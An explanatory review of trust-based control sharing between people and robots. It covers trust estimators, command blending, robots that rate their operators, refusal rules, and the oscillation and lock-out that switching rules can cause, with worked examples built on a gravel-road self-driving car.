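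The filter smooths all steering input, so it also delays the steering needed for a bend. After $\tau$ seconds, the output has covered only 63% of a sudden change. A car doing 20 km/h would slow to 12 km/h under the strong setting and travel about 3.3 metres in that time. Under the mild setting, it would slow to 16 km/h and travel about 2.2 metres. On a narrow land bridge, this delay could matter as much as the reaction time gained by slowing down.

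Xu's sample participant shows how the trigger works. Assume a loss threshold of −0.035, a gain threshold of +0.020, and a passenger who does nothing, so that only the drift formula moves the estimate. The program has been working well and then loses the road for 12 seconds:

| Three-second window | Expected trust | Trust shift | Cautious mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.8000 | +0.0320 | off |
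| Failing, 1st | 0.7882 | −0.0118 | off |
| Failing, 2nd | 0.7793 | −0.0207 | off |
| Failing, 3rd | 0.7704 | −0.0296 | off |
| Failing, 4th | 0.7615 | −0.0385 | **on** |
| Working again, 1st | 0.7708 | +0.0093 | on |
| Working again, 2nd | 0.7772 | +0.0157 | on |
| Working again, 3rd | 0.7836 | +0.0221 | off |

The mode comes on after 12 seconds of failure, more than a minute before a threshold at 0.5 would trigger a handover. But it stays on for only nine seconds, while the program is steering well again. An intervention during the failure could bring the mode on sooner, but the robot would then slow down for someone who had already noticed the problem.

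Slow losses of trust never trigger the cautious mode. If the program found the road in only half of the camera frames, this participant's trust would drift from 0.8 to 0.5 in about 12 minutes, but the trust shift would settle near −0.006. Once the mode is on, slow gains in trust don't turn it off either. With steady performance and no input from the trust buttons, the program would have to find the road in about 84% of frames to push the shift above +0.020. At 70%, trust would climb slowly and the robot would stay cautious.

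A false alarm does little harm. If OPTIMo wrongly infers distrust from the detour across the muddy field, the car drives more slowly and smoothly for a while. The altered steering takes effect only when the passenger isn't steering, and TACtiC never takes the steering away from the passenger or forces them to steer. People may not understand the hint, though. In Xu's user study, the display didn't show when the mode was on, so participants had to infer it from the robot's motion.

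### Using trust to weight the commands

Under blending, the robot's share of the steering, $\alpha$, varies with the trust estimate. In *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017) used a formula to compute the operator's trust in the robot, then scaled manual and autonomous commands by a function of that trust. They also scored the robot's trust in the operator, which set how strongly the controls pushed back on the operator's hand. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* also uses trust in both directions, with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate from noisy measurements.

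The simplest function sets $\alpha$ equal to trust. At a trust of 0.8, a passenger who holds the gamepad's stick straight cuts the program's 10-degree turn to 8 degrees. This seems reasonable if the passenger means to go straight, but the formula gives the same result if the passenger has let go of the stick, because it treats no input as a command to go straight. The car then takes every bend too wide, and more so at lower trust.

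Blending also makes a trusted program harder to correct. If trust is still 0.8 and the program steers 10 degrees towards the ditch, the passenger has to steer 40 degrees the other way to go straight. At 0.5, it would take only 10 degrees. So if the trust estimate is too high, the passenger has to steer further to correct a bad program. If it is too low, a good program contributes less than it should.

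Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. The program may steer 10 degrees left to avoid a fallen branch while the passenger steers 10 degrees right. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the car goes straight into the branch. A better estimate of trust wouldn't prevent this, because the error comes from mixing two sound plans.

Newer blending rules use an estimate of what the person wants. The overview *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists distance from obstacles and confidence in the person's inferred intent among the signals that set $\alpha$. In game-theoretic versions, the human and the robot each have their own cost function, and the rule shifts the weight according to safety and task progress.

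*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers which object an operator is reaching for from their gaze and the robot arm's movement. The system assigns a probability to each possible goal and sets the level of autonomy by the *entropy* of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the goal is. With two goals at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08 bits. As the entropy falls, the robot can do more, and control shifts gradually from teleoperation to full autonomy.

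On the gravel loop, the two goals could be the road and the wheel tracks across the field. As the passenger steered towards the tracks, the system would give that goal a higher probability, and the car could help with the detour instead of treating it as a sign of distrust. The rule would fail if the system became confident in the wrong goal. Gaze is a risky clue to the passenger's goal, since a nervous passenger may keep looking at a ditch they want to avoid.

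In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the user's share of control depends on the robot's confidence in the inferred goal and its distance from that goal. The robot takes a large share only when it is confident and close, and the user always keeps a minimum share while giving commands. When the user lets go of the controls, the robot takes over completely. This solves the wide-bend problem because the robot treats letting go as delegating control.

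### A graded level for each robot in a team

An operator working with several robots can trust some more than others. In Wang's *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, the more trusted robots get more tasks. When an operator controls a group remotely, the robot with the highest trust score becomes the leader that the others coordinate with.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, give each robot its own autonomy level. In their simulated search and rescue task, one person works with two robots to evacuate victims of an earthquake. Only the robots can detect a gas leak that could cause an explosion. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or send it to a building. If the instruction conflicts with the robot's current job, the robot may obey or refuse. Its autonomy level is

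$$L = 1 - q$$

where $q$ is the probability that it obeys a conflicting instruction. At $L = 0.9$, it refuses nine times out of ten.

The operator is too far away for the robot to read their face or posture, so the system infers trust from the messages themselves. It uses a *relational event model*, which sociologists developed to explain who contacts whom and when. Each type of message $k$ from sender $i$ to receiver $j$ has a rate:

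$$\lambda_{ijk} = \lambda_0 \exp\big(\theta_1 S_{\text{inertia}} + \theta_2 S_{\text{reciprocity}} + \theta_3 S_{\text{command}} + \theta_4 S_{\text{trust}}\big)$$

Inertia is how often the sender has previously sent this type of message to the receiver, and reciprocity is how often the receiver has messaged the sender. The command term is 1 if the sender is human. The trust term is the sender's trust in the receiver, and $\theta_4$ determines how trust changes the rate.

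Each operator first practises with one robot fixed at $L = 0.9$ and one at $L = 0.1$, then rates their trust in each on a ten-point scale. The computer uses the messages and ratings to find the $\theta$ values that make the recorded messages most probable. During the task it keeps those values fixed and uses Bayes' rule, as OPTIMo does, to infer a probability distribution over trust from each new batch of messages.

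To apply this to the gravel loop, suppose that the passenger can only ask the car what it is doing, that trust is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and that this passenger asks $e^{-2t}$ questions a minute at trust $t$, or about 0.67 at low trust and 0.20 at high trust. If the passenger asks three questions in two minutes, the probability of low trust rises to 93% and expected trust falls to about 0.24. Two minutes of silence would raise expected trust to about 0.63. But a passenger who has stopped paying attention is also silent, and the formula would count that silence as evidence of trust.

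If $L$ equals expected trust, the car would refuse about a quarter of conflicting instructions from the passenger who asked three questions and 63% of those from the silent passenger. So a passenger who trusted the car and told it to cross the muddy field would probably stay on the gravel. Two of Li and Zhang's 16 participants suggested adding a manual override.

Li and Zhang suggest that safety-critical systems could use a pessimistic summary of the distribution instead of the average. In the silent passenger's case, the pessimistic value would be 0.2, and the robot would obey far more often. That reduces the risk of overruling a distrustful person, but in the rescue task it also makes the robot more likely to leave a gas leak when told to. Which error is worse depends on whether the person or the robot is right about the danger, which can't be determined from trust alone.

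Li and Zhang's robot matches its autonomy to trust only during stable periods of teamwork. During short periods of upheaval, at the start or after something has damaged trust, it tries to repair trust instead. It may explain a refusal, ask for confirmation before acting against an instruction, apologise, or state how likely an explosion is. Li and Zhang give no numerical test for when upheaval begins, so a designer would have to supply one, perhaps something like Xu's trust shift.

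Repairing trust differs from maximising it, because a robot that gives up control whenever doing so raises trust may teach its operator to take advantage of it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three controllers for a robot merging into a lane occupied by a person. The controller that gave way received the highest trust rating (a median of 5), but people learned to exploit it and pushed further ahead over repeated encounters. An assertive controller got the person to yield but was rated 2, while an adaptive one was about as effective at this and was rated 3.

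### Losing control abruptly or gradually

At 20 km/h the gravel car covers about 5.6 metres a second. If a threshold rule hands control to the passenger mid-bend while their hands are off the gamepad, the car straightens and heads for the edge. This is immediately dangerous, but the passenger also gets an immediate signal that something has changed.

Gradual blending avoids that jolt. Suppose $\alpha$ equals trust and falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over 100 seconds. In a bend that needs 10 degrees of steering, a car with an idle passenger steers 8 degrees at first and 5 by the end. Control never shifts all at once, so the passenger can more easily miss the change. The car could instead announce a handover when trust falls below a threshold, then lower $\alpha$ to 0 over several seconds. That would remove the jolt without stretching the change over minutes, but the passenger would still have to be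 ready by the end.

The 2025 overview of shared autonomy warns that opaque, unpredictable systems, and those that often override people without clear justification, can frustrate users and erode their trust. A trust-based rule can cause the same problem, because an unexplained change of control may lower the trust estimate that determines the next change.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* lets the user decide when to hand over control. The robot moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, and the user can let go once the inference looks right. The gravel car used a cruder version of this in 2014, when letting go of a button gave the steering back to the program. Neither system needs to estimate trust to time the handover.

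## Models in which the robot rates its operator and may override commands

A rule that gives the passenger the steering when trust falls assumes that the passenger can steer, but most of the estimators described so far track only the passenger's trust in the car. Artificial trust is the robot's rating of its operator, which the robot can use to decide who does the next job or how much of a command to carry out. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) review both kinds of trust in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* and note that most research still concerns people's trust in robots.

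### Matching a person's capabilities to a task

Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, built one model for both directions. It describes a person or robot by a set of capabilities, each between 0 and 1, and a task by the minimum level of each capability that it requires. The capabilities may be skills, such as steering, or qualities such as honesty. Trust is the probability that whoever does the task will succeed at it:

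$$\tau = \int \prod_i \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_i (r_i-\lambda_i)}}\right]^{\zeta_i} \text{bel}(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

Here $r_i$ is the level of capability $i$ the task requires and $\lambda_i$ is the level the person has. Nobody can observe $\lambda_i$ directly, so the model averages over $\text{bel}(\lambda)$, a distribution of the levels the person might have. $\beta_i$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises as capability passes the requirement, and $\zeta_i$ adjusts the shape of the curve. With $\beta = 10$, $\zeta = 1$ and a requirement of 0.6, a person at 0.5 has a 27% chance of success and one at 0.7 has a 73% chance.

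When the robot is the one doing the rating, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make $\beta_i$ extremely large. The curve becomes a step, so the person succeeds if they meet every requirement and fails otherwise. The robot stores only a range for each capability, from $\ell_i$ to $u_i$, and treats every level inside it as equally likely. The integral then reduces to one fraction per capability:

$$\tau = \prod_i \psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \le \ell_i \\ \dfrac{u_i - r_i}{u_i - \ell_i} & \text{if } \ell_i < r_i < u_i \\ 0 & \text{if } r_i \ge u_i \end{cases}$$

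Each range starts at 0 to 1, because the robot knows nothing about the person. Every time the robot watches the person attempt a task, it adjusts the ranges as follows:

| Outcome | Requirement below the range | Requirement inside the range | Requirement above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No change | Bottom rises to the requirement | Top rises to the requirement |
| Failure | Bottom falls to the requirement | Top falls to the requirement | No change |

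The robot does not change its estimated range for the operator's ability when the operator succeeds at a very easy task or fails at a very hard one. Failing at a very easy task or succeeding at a very hard one widens the range, and any result on a task of intermediate difficulty narrows it.

Suppose the gravel car rates its passenger on steering and on perception, meaning how well the passenger sees what is ahead. The numbers are invented:

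| Event | Steering needed | Perception needed | Result | Steering range afterwards | Perception range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend in good light | 0.5 | 0.3 | Success | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Washed-out edge in shade | 0.4 | 0.6 | Success | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Land bridge at speed | 0.9 | 0.4 | Failure | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1 |

The next obstacle is a fallen branch in deep shade, which needs 0.6 for steering and 0.7 for perception. The passenger's steering fraction is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the perception fraction is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so trust in the passenger is about 0.38. Suppose the car rates itself in the same way, with a steering range of 0.8 to 1 and a perception range of 0.5 to 0.9, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.50. If the task goes to whoever has the higher score, the car steers around the branch.

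Before the land bridge, the passenger would have scored 0.60 for the branch and would have steered. The failure on the bridge changed the assignment for a poor reason. The passenger probably failed because the steering was difficult, but the update rule counts a failure against every capability the task needed, so it also lowered the bottom of the perception range from 0.6 to 0.4. If the failure had counted only against steering, the score would have been 0.56 and the passenger would still have steered around the branch.

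Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also describe a slower method that uses the person's whole record. The robot calculates the person's success rate for each kind of task, then searches for the ranges that best reproduce all those rates. If a person fails on narrow bridges but succeeds at every other task that needs sharp eyes, the robot would lower its rating of their perception only slightly. The method requires many observations of each person.

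They tested this method only in simulation. A simulated person with two fixed capabilities attempted randomly generated tasks, usually succeeding when both capabilities met the task's requirements and usually failing otherwise. The robot's estimates of these capabilities grew more accurate with more tasks. This shows that the method can recover a person's capabilities if people behave as the model assumes. The simulation did not cover how real operators' capabilities change as they tire and learn.

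The experiment with real people tested their trust in a robot, rather than a robot's trust in them. The 284 participants, recruited online, rated how much sensing and processing ability each of four driving tasks demanded of a self-driving car. They then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and rated their trust in it to do the fourth. The model's average error was 0.196 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.220 for a model that compares the wording of task descriptions and 0.280 for one similar to OPTIMo. Describing tasks by their requirements helps predict how people carry trust from one task to another, but this result doesn't establish that a robot can rate a driver. The method also needs someone to rate each task's requirements numerically, and Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

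### Scaling down a crane operator's commands

A robot can also use its rating of a person while the two are working together. Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) did this in *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, using a simulated crane that carried a hanging load through a maze. The operator moved a target with a joystick, and a controller swung the load after it, about a second behind. After each trial the program measured how far the load had strayed from the path the operator had drawn. A large deviation meant the controller couldn't follow that path, so the program lowered its trust in the operator. It judged each deviation against the operator's own history.

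On the next trial, the trust value $\tau$ changed the operator's input in two ways:

$$\tilde v = \tau v, \qquad \omega = \omega_{\min} + (\omega_{\max} - \omega_{\min})\,\tau^{\eta}$$

The first formula slows the target to $\tau v$ when the operator requests a speed $v$ with the joystick. The second sets $\omega$, the fastest joystick movement that a filter lets through. The exponent $\eta$ shapes how $\omega$ changes with trust. Trust stays between 0.1 and 1, so even the least trusted operator can move the target at a tenth of the requested speed.

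When trust adapted over time, the controller needed less effort to follow the operators' paths (p < 0.01). Some of this gain is expected, because slower and smoother paths are easier to follow. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that the changes can make tasks take longer, but regard the extra time as necessary to keep the load stable.

The rating measures only how easily the machine can follow a command. An operator who jerks the joystick to keep the load away from a person on the ground would get a lower trust rating, because the path is hard for the machine to follow. If the operator had to swerve again on the next trial, the program would soften the movement. Broad and colleagues keep a human in control because people are good at perceiving a changing scene, but their rating doesn't measure perception.

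### Estimating trust in both directions

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* describes a control system for a remotely operated mobile robot. Like Saeidi and colleagues' haptic system, it combines the robot's trust in the operator with the operator's trust in the robot. It treats the two trust values as a hidden state that changes over time and uses a Kalman filter to estimate them from several factors that affect trust. The estimates then set the weights in a receding-horizon controller, the simulate-and-repeat method that Saeidi and Wang used.

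A Kalman filter first predicts the next value and then corrects the prediction with a measurement:

$$\hat x = x^- + K(z - x^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

Here $x^-$ is the prediction, $z$ is the measurement, and $P$ and $R$ are their respective variances, which express how unreliable each one is. For example, suppose a filter with a single trust value predicts that the robot's trust in its operator is 0.70, with a variance of 0.01. The operator then clips an obstacle, and their recent driving is measured at 0.40, with a variance of 0.03. $K$ is 0.25, so the new estimate is 0.625. If the variance of the measurement were three times as large, $K$ would be 0.1 and the estimate would fall only to 0.67. The filter limits how much one mistake lowers a rating, but it also responds slowly when an operator has become unreliable.

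A stripped-down controller with one steering angle shows what the weights do. It picks the angle $u$ that minimises

$$J = w_H (u - u_H)^2 + w_R (u - u_R)^2 + w_S (u - u_{\text{last}})^2$$

The first term penalises departing from the human's command, the second from the robot's, and the third from the last angle used. Suppose the weight on the human's command equals the robot's trust in the operator (0.7), the weight on the robot's command equals the operator's trust in the robot (0.8), and $w_S$ is 0. If the robot commands 10 degrees and the operator commands straight ahead, the steering angle is about 5.3 degrees. If the robot's trust in the operator then falls to 0.2, the angle becomes 8 degrees. With $w_S = 1$, the angle moves from 5.3 towards 8 degrees gradually, reaching about 6.7 degrees at the next step and 7.3 at the one after. A higher $w_S$ makes the path smoother but the robot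 slower to react.

A real receding-horizon controller adds up such costs over several future steps, and a designer can forbid any path that hits something. This would prevent the averaged command from sending the car into the branch, because the controller checks where the combined command leads. The stripped-down version also produces the same steering when both trust values are 0.9 as when both are 0.2, because only their ratio matters. The robot should slow down or stop when neither side is reliable, and the designer has to add a separate rule for that.

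Twenty people each used the full system and the versions it was compared with in a navigation task, where they gave the robot a goal and steered with its assistance. Compared with a version that switched control entirely between human and robot, the full system reduced operators' workload by 14.3% and raised usability by 9.9%. It also balanced quick response with smooth paths. This comparison can't show how much the trust estimates contributed, because smooth sharing could reduce workload even with fixed weights. Testing that would require a version that shares control just as smoothly but ignores trust.

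### Whether a person can do a task and whether they will

These ratings mostly concern skill. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Centeio Jorge (2026) argues that a robot also needs to estimate willingness, because a skilled person may choose not to do a task. The qualities that matter also depend on the task and its surroundings. If success only requires arriving on time, punctuality may be the only one that matters.

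The dissertation illustrates this with a car that gives its human driver instructions and takes over if it detects danger. To decide when to intervene, the car has to predict whether the driver will follow an instruction such as not to change lanes, which depends partly on how much the driver trusts the car. A highly skilled driver who thinks the car's warnings are usually wrong may ignore a correct one. So a robot that rates its operator still needs an estimate of operator trust like OPTIMo's, and an error in that estimate also distorts the rating.

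Willingness proved hard to observe in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024), a study in which 54 people helped two artificial teammates collect items in a simple online supermarket game. The researchers varied the participants' ability, benevolence towards the teammates and integrity, then looked for signs of these in how people played. The signs influenced trustworthiness, but people's strategies and their weighing of effort against reward mattered more. A robot could easily misread such choices. For example, a passenger who lets the gravel car drive the dull stretches to save effort for the difficult ones might look unwilling to help.

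Asking people for their preferences is a simpler approach. In a later experiment from the dissertation, participants did a simulated search-and-rescue task with two virtual robots. One divided the tasks according to what the participant had said they were willing to do, while the other split them equally by effort. People wanted the robots to consider their preferences in non-critical work, but in urgent work they put efficiency first. Participants who could change the plan seemed more engaged than those who couldn't. Since the emergency was imaginary, the experiment can't show whether people would accept the same priorities in a real one.

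Such ratings also can't be checked directly. Centeio Jorge points out that nobody has an objective measure of a person's trustworthiness, and that people's views of themselves may differ from how they behave. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues knew the correct rating in their simulation only because they had invented the person. As a partial remedy, Centeio Jorge suggests comparing a model with a baseline that gives everyone the same trust value, to see whether the team performs better with the model.

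### When a robot should refuse a command

Some machines can't work without modifying their operators' commands. Broad and colleagues give the example of the JAS-39 fighter, which a pilot can't fly without the flight computer's help because of its shape. A robot may also have information its operator lacks, as when Li and Zhang's rescue robots detect a gas leak. In *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues go further and treat trust between humans and machines as determining whether a machine will accept a human's command, as well as whether the human will use the machine.

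Li and Zhang's robot refuses more often when its operator trusts it more, whatever the operator's skill, so an expert who trusts the robot gets more refusals than a novice who doesn't. A robot that used artificial trust, meaning its own trust in the operator, would instead defer to the expert and refuse the novice more often. This kind of trust is the more relevant basis for refusing commands.

It can still lead to a bad refusal, because an operator may know something that the robot can't sense. Suppose the passenger in the gravel car sees a child behind a parked truck and swerves onto the grass. The car's camera shows an empty road. A simple rule would have the car refuse if

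$$(1 - p)\,C_{\text{obey}} > p\,C_{\text{refuse}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the command is right, $C_{\text{obey}}$ is the harm from obeying a wrong command and $C_{\text{refuse}}$ is the harm from refusing a right one. Let $p$ be the passenger's 0.38 from the earlier example and the harm of an unnecessary detour onto the grass be 1. If hitting the child counts as 1,000, the car should clearly obey. But the car hasn't detected the child, so it might put the harm of refusing at 0.5, for an annoyed passenger. It would then compare 0.62 with 0.19 and refuse. A more accurate rating of the passenger wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the car's estimate of the harm.

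A better design would treat the command as evidence. Suppose that one stretch of road in a hundred contains a danger the camera misses, and that the passenger swerves in half of those cases. If this passenger swerves for no good reason only 1% of the time, a swerve raises the probability of an unseen danger from 1% to 34%. For a passenger who swerves needlessly 10% of the time, the probability rises to only 5%. The rating therefore affects how strongly a command counts as evidence of danger. Even a 5% chance is enough to justify obeying when a life may be at stake and a needless swerve only takes the car across the grass. The method works less well when obeying is also dangerous, for example if the swerve leads into the ditch.

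A low rating may also be unfair, and the person may never get a chance to disprove it. The model of Azevedo-Sa and colleagues updates only when the robot sees the person attempt something. After the failure on the land bridge, the car takes over whenever there is a branch in the shade, so the passenger never gets another chance to steer around one. A single success at that task would raise their score from 0.38 to 1. Centeio Jorge notes that distrust may also make a person less trustworthy in a given situation, because someone who believes a robot distrusts them is likely to cooperate less. People also have reason to fear a low rating if it follows them elsewhere, since they could lose a job because of it.

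A designer can reduce these effects by giving low-rated operators regular turns at tasks where mistakes would do little harm, and by widening the ranges as old observations go out of date. The designer could also let operators see and challenge their ratings. These measures help with mistaken ratings, but they reduce performance somewhat while the robot finds out whether the person has improved. They also don't help an operator who acts only in emergencies, such as a safety driver.

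Blending the two commands also makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards. If the passenger steers 10 degrees to the right but the car turns only 4 and a wheel goes into the ditch, neither the passenger nor the program chose that path. The passenger may not even know the car reduced the command. Centeio Jorge warns that full autonomy distances people from responsibility for outcomes, and silent blending can do the same while their hands are still on the controls. A log of both commands would show an investigator what happened, but it wouldn't help the passenger at the time. An open refusal is clearer than a partial one because the passenger knows the car has rejected the command and can try something else.

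Explanations can make a refusal even clearer, but Centeio Jorge warns that telling people about a low rating may damage the working relationship. The operator can check or dispute a fact such as "there is gas in that building", but "your success rate is too low" is only a judgement about them. This suggests that a robot with no reason to refuse except the rating should ask the operator to confirm the command instead. However, there may not be time for confirmation, for example when a car is heading for a ditch.

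A robot with hard limits doesn't need to rate its operator. The car could refuse any command that would bring its wheels within half a metre of the ditch. Some aircraft and cars already override their operators near a physical limit in this way. Everyone can learn the limit in advance, and it is the same for experts and novices. It fails in the rare case where crossing it is the safest choice, for instance if the car can avoid the child only by going into the ditch. A limit can also apply to the robot's own power, as in Broad and colleagues' rule that trust never drops below 0.1. On the crane, that rule guarantees the operator at least a tenth of the requested speed, which may be too little in an emergency.

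A human veto handles the rare case in which the passenger is right and the car is wrong, but it weakens the protection against bad commands. If the gravel car obeyed any repeated command, a passenger who had seen the child could insist, but so could one who was panicking or had misread the road. Whether the car obeys could depend on the worst outcome the command might cause. A second press of the button could be enough to take the car across the muddy field, where the likely harm is a stuck vehicle. Near the ditch, the designer has to decide in advance whether passenger error or camera error is the greater danger, and the answer may differ between a research track and a public road.

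## Stability analysis: oscillation, hysteresis and lock-out

Every change of control affects how much of the robot's work the operator sees, and so affects the trust that determines the next change. A rule that looks sensible at each moment can therefore pass control back and forth forever, or leave it permanently with the wrong party. Both can happen even if the robot knows the operator's trust exactly.

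### A loop that keeps switching

The following example is invented for illustration and doesn't come from any study. The gravel car is on a stretch of road that it handles badly. In each step that it drives, the passenger's trust moves a fifth of the way towards 0.3. In each step that the passenger drives, the memory of the bad steering fades and trust moves a fifth of the way towards 0.8:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + 0.2\,(g - T_k), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if the robot drives} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the human drives} \end{cases}$$

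Suppose the car drives whenever trust is at least 0.5. Starting from 0.8, trust falls to 0.70, 0.62, 0.56, 0.50 and then 0.46, when the passenger gets the steering. One step later trust is 0.53 and the car takes over again, and a step after that trust is 0.48 and the passenger is back in control. From then on, control changes every step or two.

Hysteresis slows the oscillation. If the car gives up control when inferred trust falls below 0.4 and takes it back when trust rises above 0.6, the car drives for six steps, the passenger drives for four, and the pattern repeats.

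| Thresholds (off / on) | Robot drives for | Human drives for | Range of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 or 2 steps | 1 step | 0.46 to 0.56 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 6 steps | 4 steps | 0.39 to 0.63 |
| 0.35 / 0.65 | 9 steps | 5 steps | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.25 / 0.6 | All the time | Never | Settles at 0.3 |

In the first three rows, the robot drives between 57% and 64% of the time. Hysteresis makes control change less often but barely affects each driver's share of the driving. It also doesn't end the cycle, which continues whenever trust approaches a level below the lower threshold while the robot drives (here 0.3) and a level above the upper threshold while the human drives (here 0.8). Xu's paired thresholds in TACtiC could cycle in the same way, although there the car would only speed up and slow down.

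Blending behaves better in this example. If the robot's share $\alpha$ of the steering equals trust, and trust moves towards a matching mixture of 0.3 and 0.8, the rule becomes

$$T_{k+1} = 0.8\,T_k + 0.2\,(0.8 - 0.5\,\alpha)$$

Trust then settles at about 0.53, and each step removes 30% of the remaining gap. But if $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a range of trust narrower than about 0.06, each correction overshoots by more than the last error and the oscillation returns. To prevent this, the range has to be wider than 0.1 if the trust reading is one step old, and wider than about 0.15 if it is two steps old. A slow estimator therefore needs a more gradual blending rule. A single threshold is the steepest rule, since $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1 at one point.

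### Stuck in one mode

In the last row of the table the cycle disappears, but the result is arguably worse. Trust sinks to 0.3 and stays there, and the car goes on driving because that is above the threshold of 0.25. The passenger can still take the steering by pressing the button, but under this rule the car will never offer it.

The opposite failure is *lock-out*, in which the robot never regains control. Suppose trust does not change while the passenger drives, because the passenger learns nothing about the car's steering. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, trust falls to 0.38, the passenger takes over, and trust stays at 0.38. If an engineer then fixes the car so that its driving would pull trust towards 0.8, four steps of good driving would lift trust above 0.6. But the car cannot drive until trust is already above 0.6.

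A blended rule would let the repaired car regain trust, because at a trust of 0.3 it would still do 30% of the steering. If trust rose in proportion to the car's share, it would take about ten steps to reach 0.6. Trust would recover this way only if the passenger could tell good steering from bad when the car contributes less than a third of it.

The most direct model of lock-out comes from Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, who model how a person chooses between automatic and manual control. The person holds a belief $B$ about how capable the automation is, which changes in one of two ways:

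$$B_n = \begin{cases} B_{n-1} + \dfrac{1}{b_1}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1}) & \text{if the person can observe the capability } C \\[2mm] B_{n-1} + \dfrac{1}{b_0}\,(B_{\text{initial}} - B_{n-1}) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Trust follows this belief with some inertia and random variation, and self-confidence follows a similar belief about the person's own skill. The person switches to automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than $\theta$, and to manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than $\theta$. Otherwise, they stay in the current mode. This is also hysteresis, but in the operator's behavior rather than the robot's allocation rule.

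Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant, in which faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls. Operators usually stayed in one mode for an entire four-minute trial. With $\theta = 0$, the simulated operators switched constantly and the model explained 6% of the variance. With $\theta = 0.7$, they never changed their first choice and it explained 4%. With $\theta = 0.27$, it explained between 74% and 79%, depending on the experimental condition. Gao and Lee chose this and other parameter values partly by fitting the model to the same data, so these figures don't show how well it would predict a new group.

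With a threshold of 0.27, an operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.6 would stop using the automation when trust fell below 0.33 and return only when it rose above 0.87. If their self-confidence were above 0.73, trust would have to exceed 1, so only random variation or a loss of self-confidence could bring them back. Frequent switching like that in the first example is therefore more likely to come from a robot's rule than from people's own choices, at least in tasks like this one.

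The second line of the belief equation produces the lock-out. Gao and Lee simulated automation that fails and then recovers to work better than manual control. In one version, operators could always observe its capability, as air traffic controllers can with a radar even while ignoring its advice. In the other, they could observe it only while using it, as with a photocopier's automatic sorter. Reliance was the same in both versions until the automation recovered. After that, operators who could always observe its capability returned to it sooner, while the others tended to stay with manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust in an automatic pump didn't fully recover in one earlier experiment, while participants in two others returned to recovered automation without delay.

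Lock-out in their model need not be permanent, because a belief that gets no new evidence drifts back to its initial value. With the setting they used ($b_0 = 50$), it gets halfway back in about 34 steps. Someone may therefore eventually try the automation again if they started out with a good opinion of it, but the drift gives an initial sceptic no reason to.

The remedy is therefore to let the operator judge the robot while driving by hand. The gravel car could show on the laptop the path it would have steered, so that the passenger could compare it with their own. In the pasteurisation study, some operators heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant. Gao and Lee fitted their model to these operators with $b_1 = 2$, so that belief moved halfway to the truth at each step. For operators who heard meaningless noise they used $b_1 = 10$, so that belief moved only a tenth of the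 way.

A trust estimator can hide a lock-out or cause one, depending on how it treats manual steering that the robot handed over. OPTIMo's drift formula raises the estimate whenever the program finds the road, whether or not the passenger is watching. If the program kept processing camera images during manual steering, drift alone would lift the estimate for Xu's sample participant from 0.38 to 0.60 in under two minutes. The car would then take back control from someone whose trust might not have changed. But if the program treated that steering as a series of interventions, the estimate would keep falling, because the model would count the car's own handover as evidence of distrust. A designer who adds switching to such a model has to mark the steering that the robot handed over and exclude it from the evidence.

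Initial trust can also determine where a loop ends up. *Mutually Stabilized Correction in Physical Demonstration* describes agents whose trust in one another weights how they move, with trust changing according to how much a neighbour helps. When two agents try to meet, they converge if their initial trust values sum to a positive number. If the sum is negative, the distance between them grows without limit in a finite time. This result is for two agents following known equations, so it leaves open whether a human partner would behave this way.

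### How different operators change the loop

The examples so far use one speed for gaining and losing trust. Williams and colleagues divided supervisors into ambivalent (59.2%), pessimistic (32.6%) and optimistic (8.2%) groups and fitted separate speeds for good and bad performance to each. Those percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two of the 51 participants seem to be missing from the grouping.

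In their trust equation, the coefficient $A$, which multiplies the old trust value, sets how quickly trust approaches a resting level. If one step is one second, as the way they measure performance suggests, trust closes half of the gap to that level in roughly these times:

| Group | Team doing worse than average | Team doing better than average | Effect of performance ($B$), worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
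| Ambivalent | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 24.2 / 8.9 |
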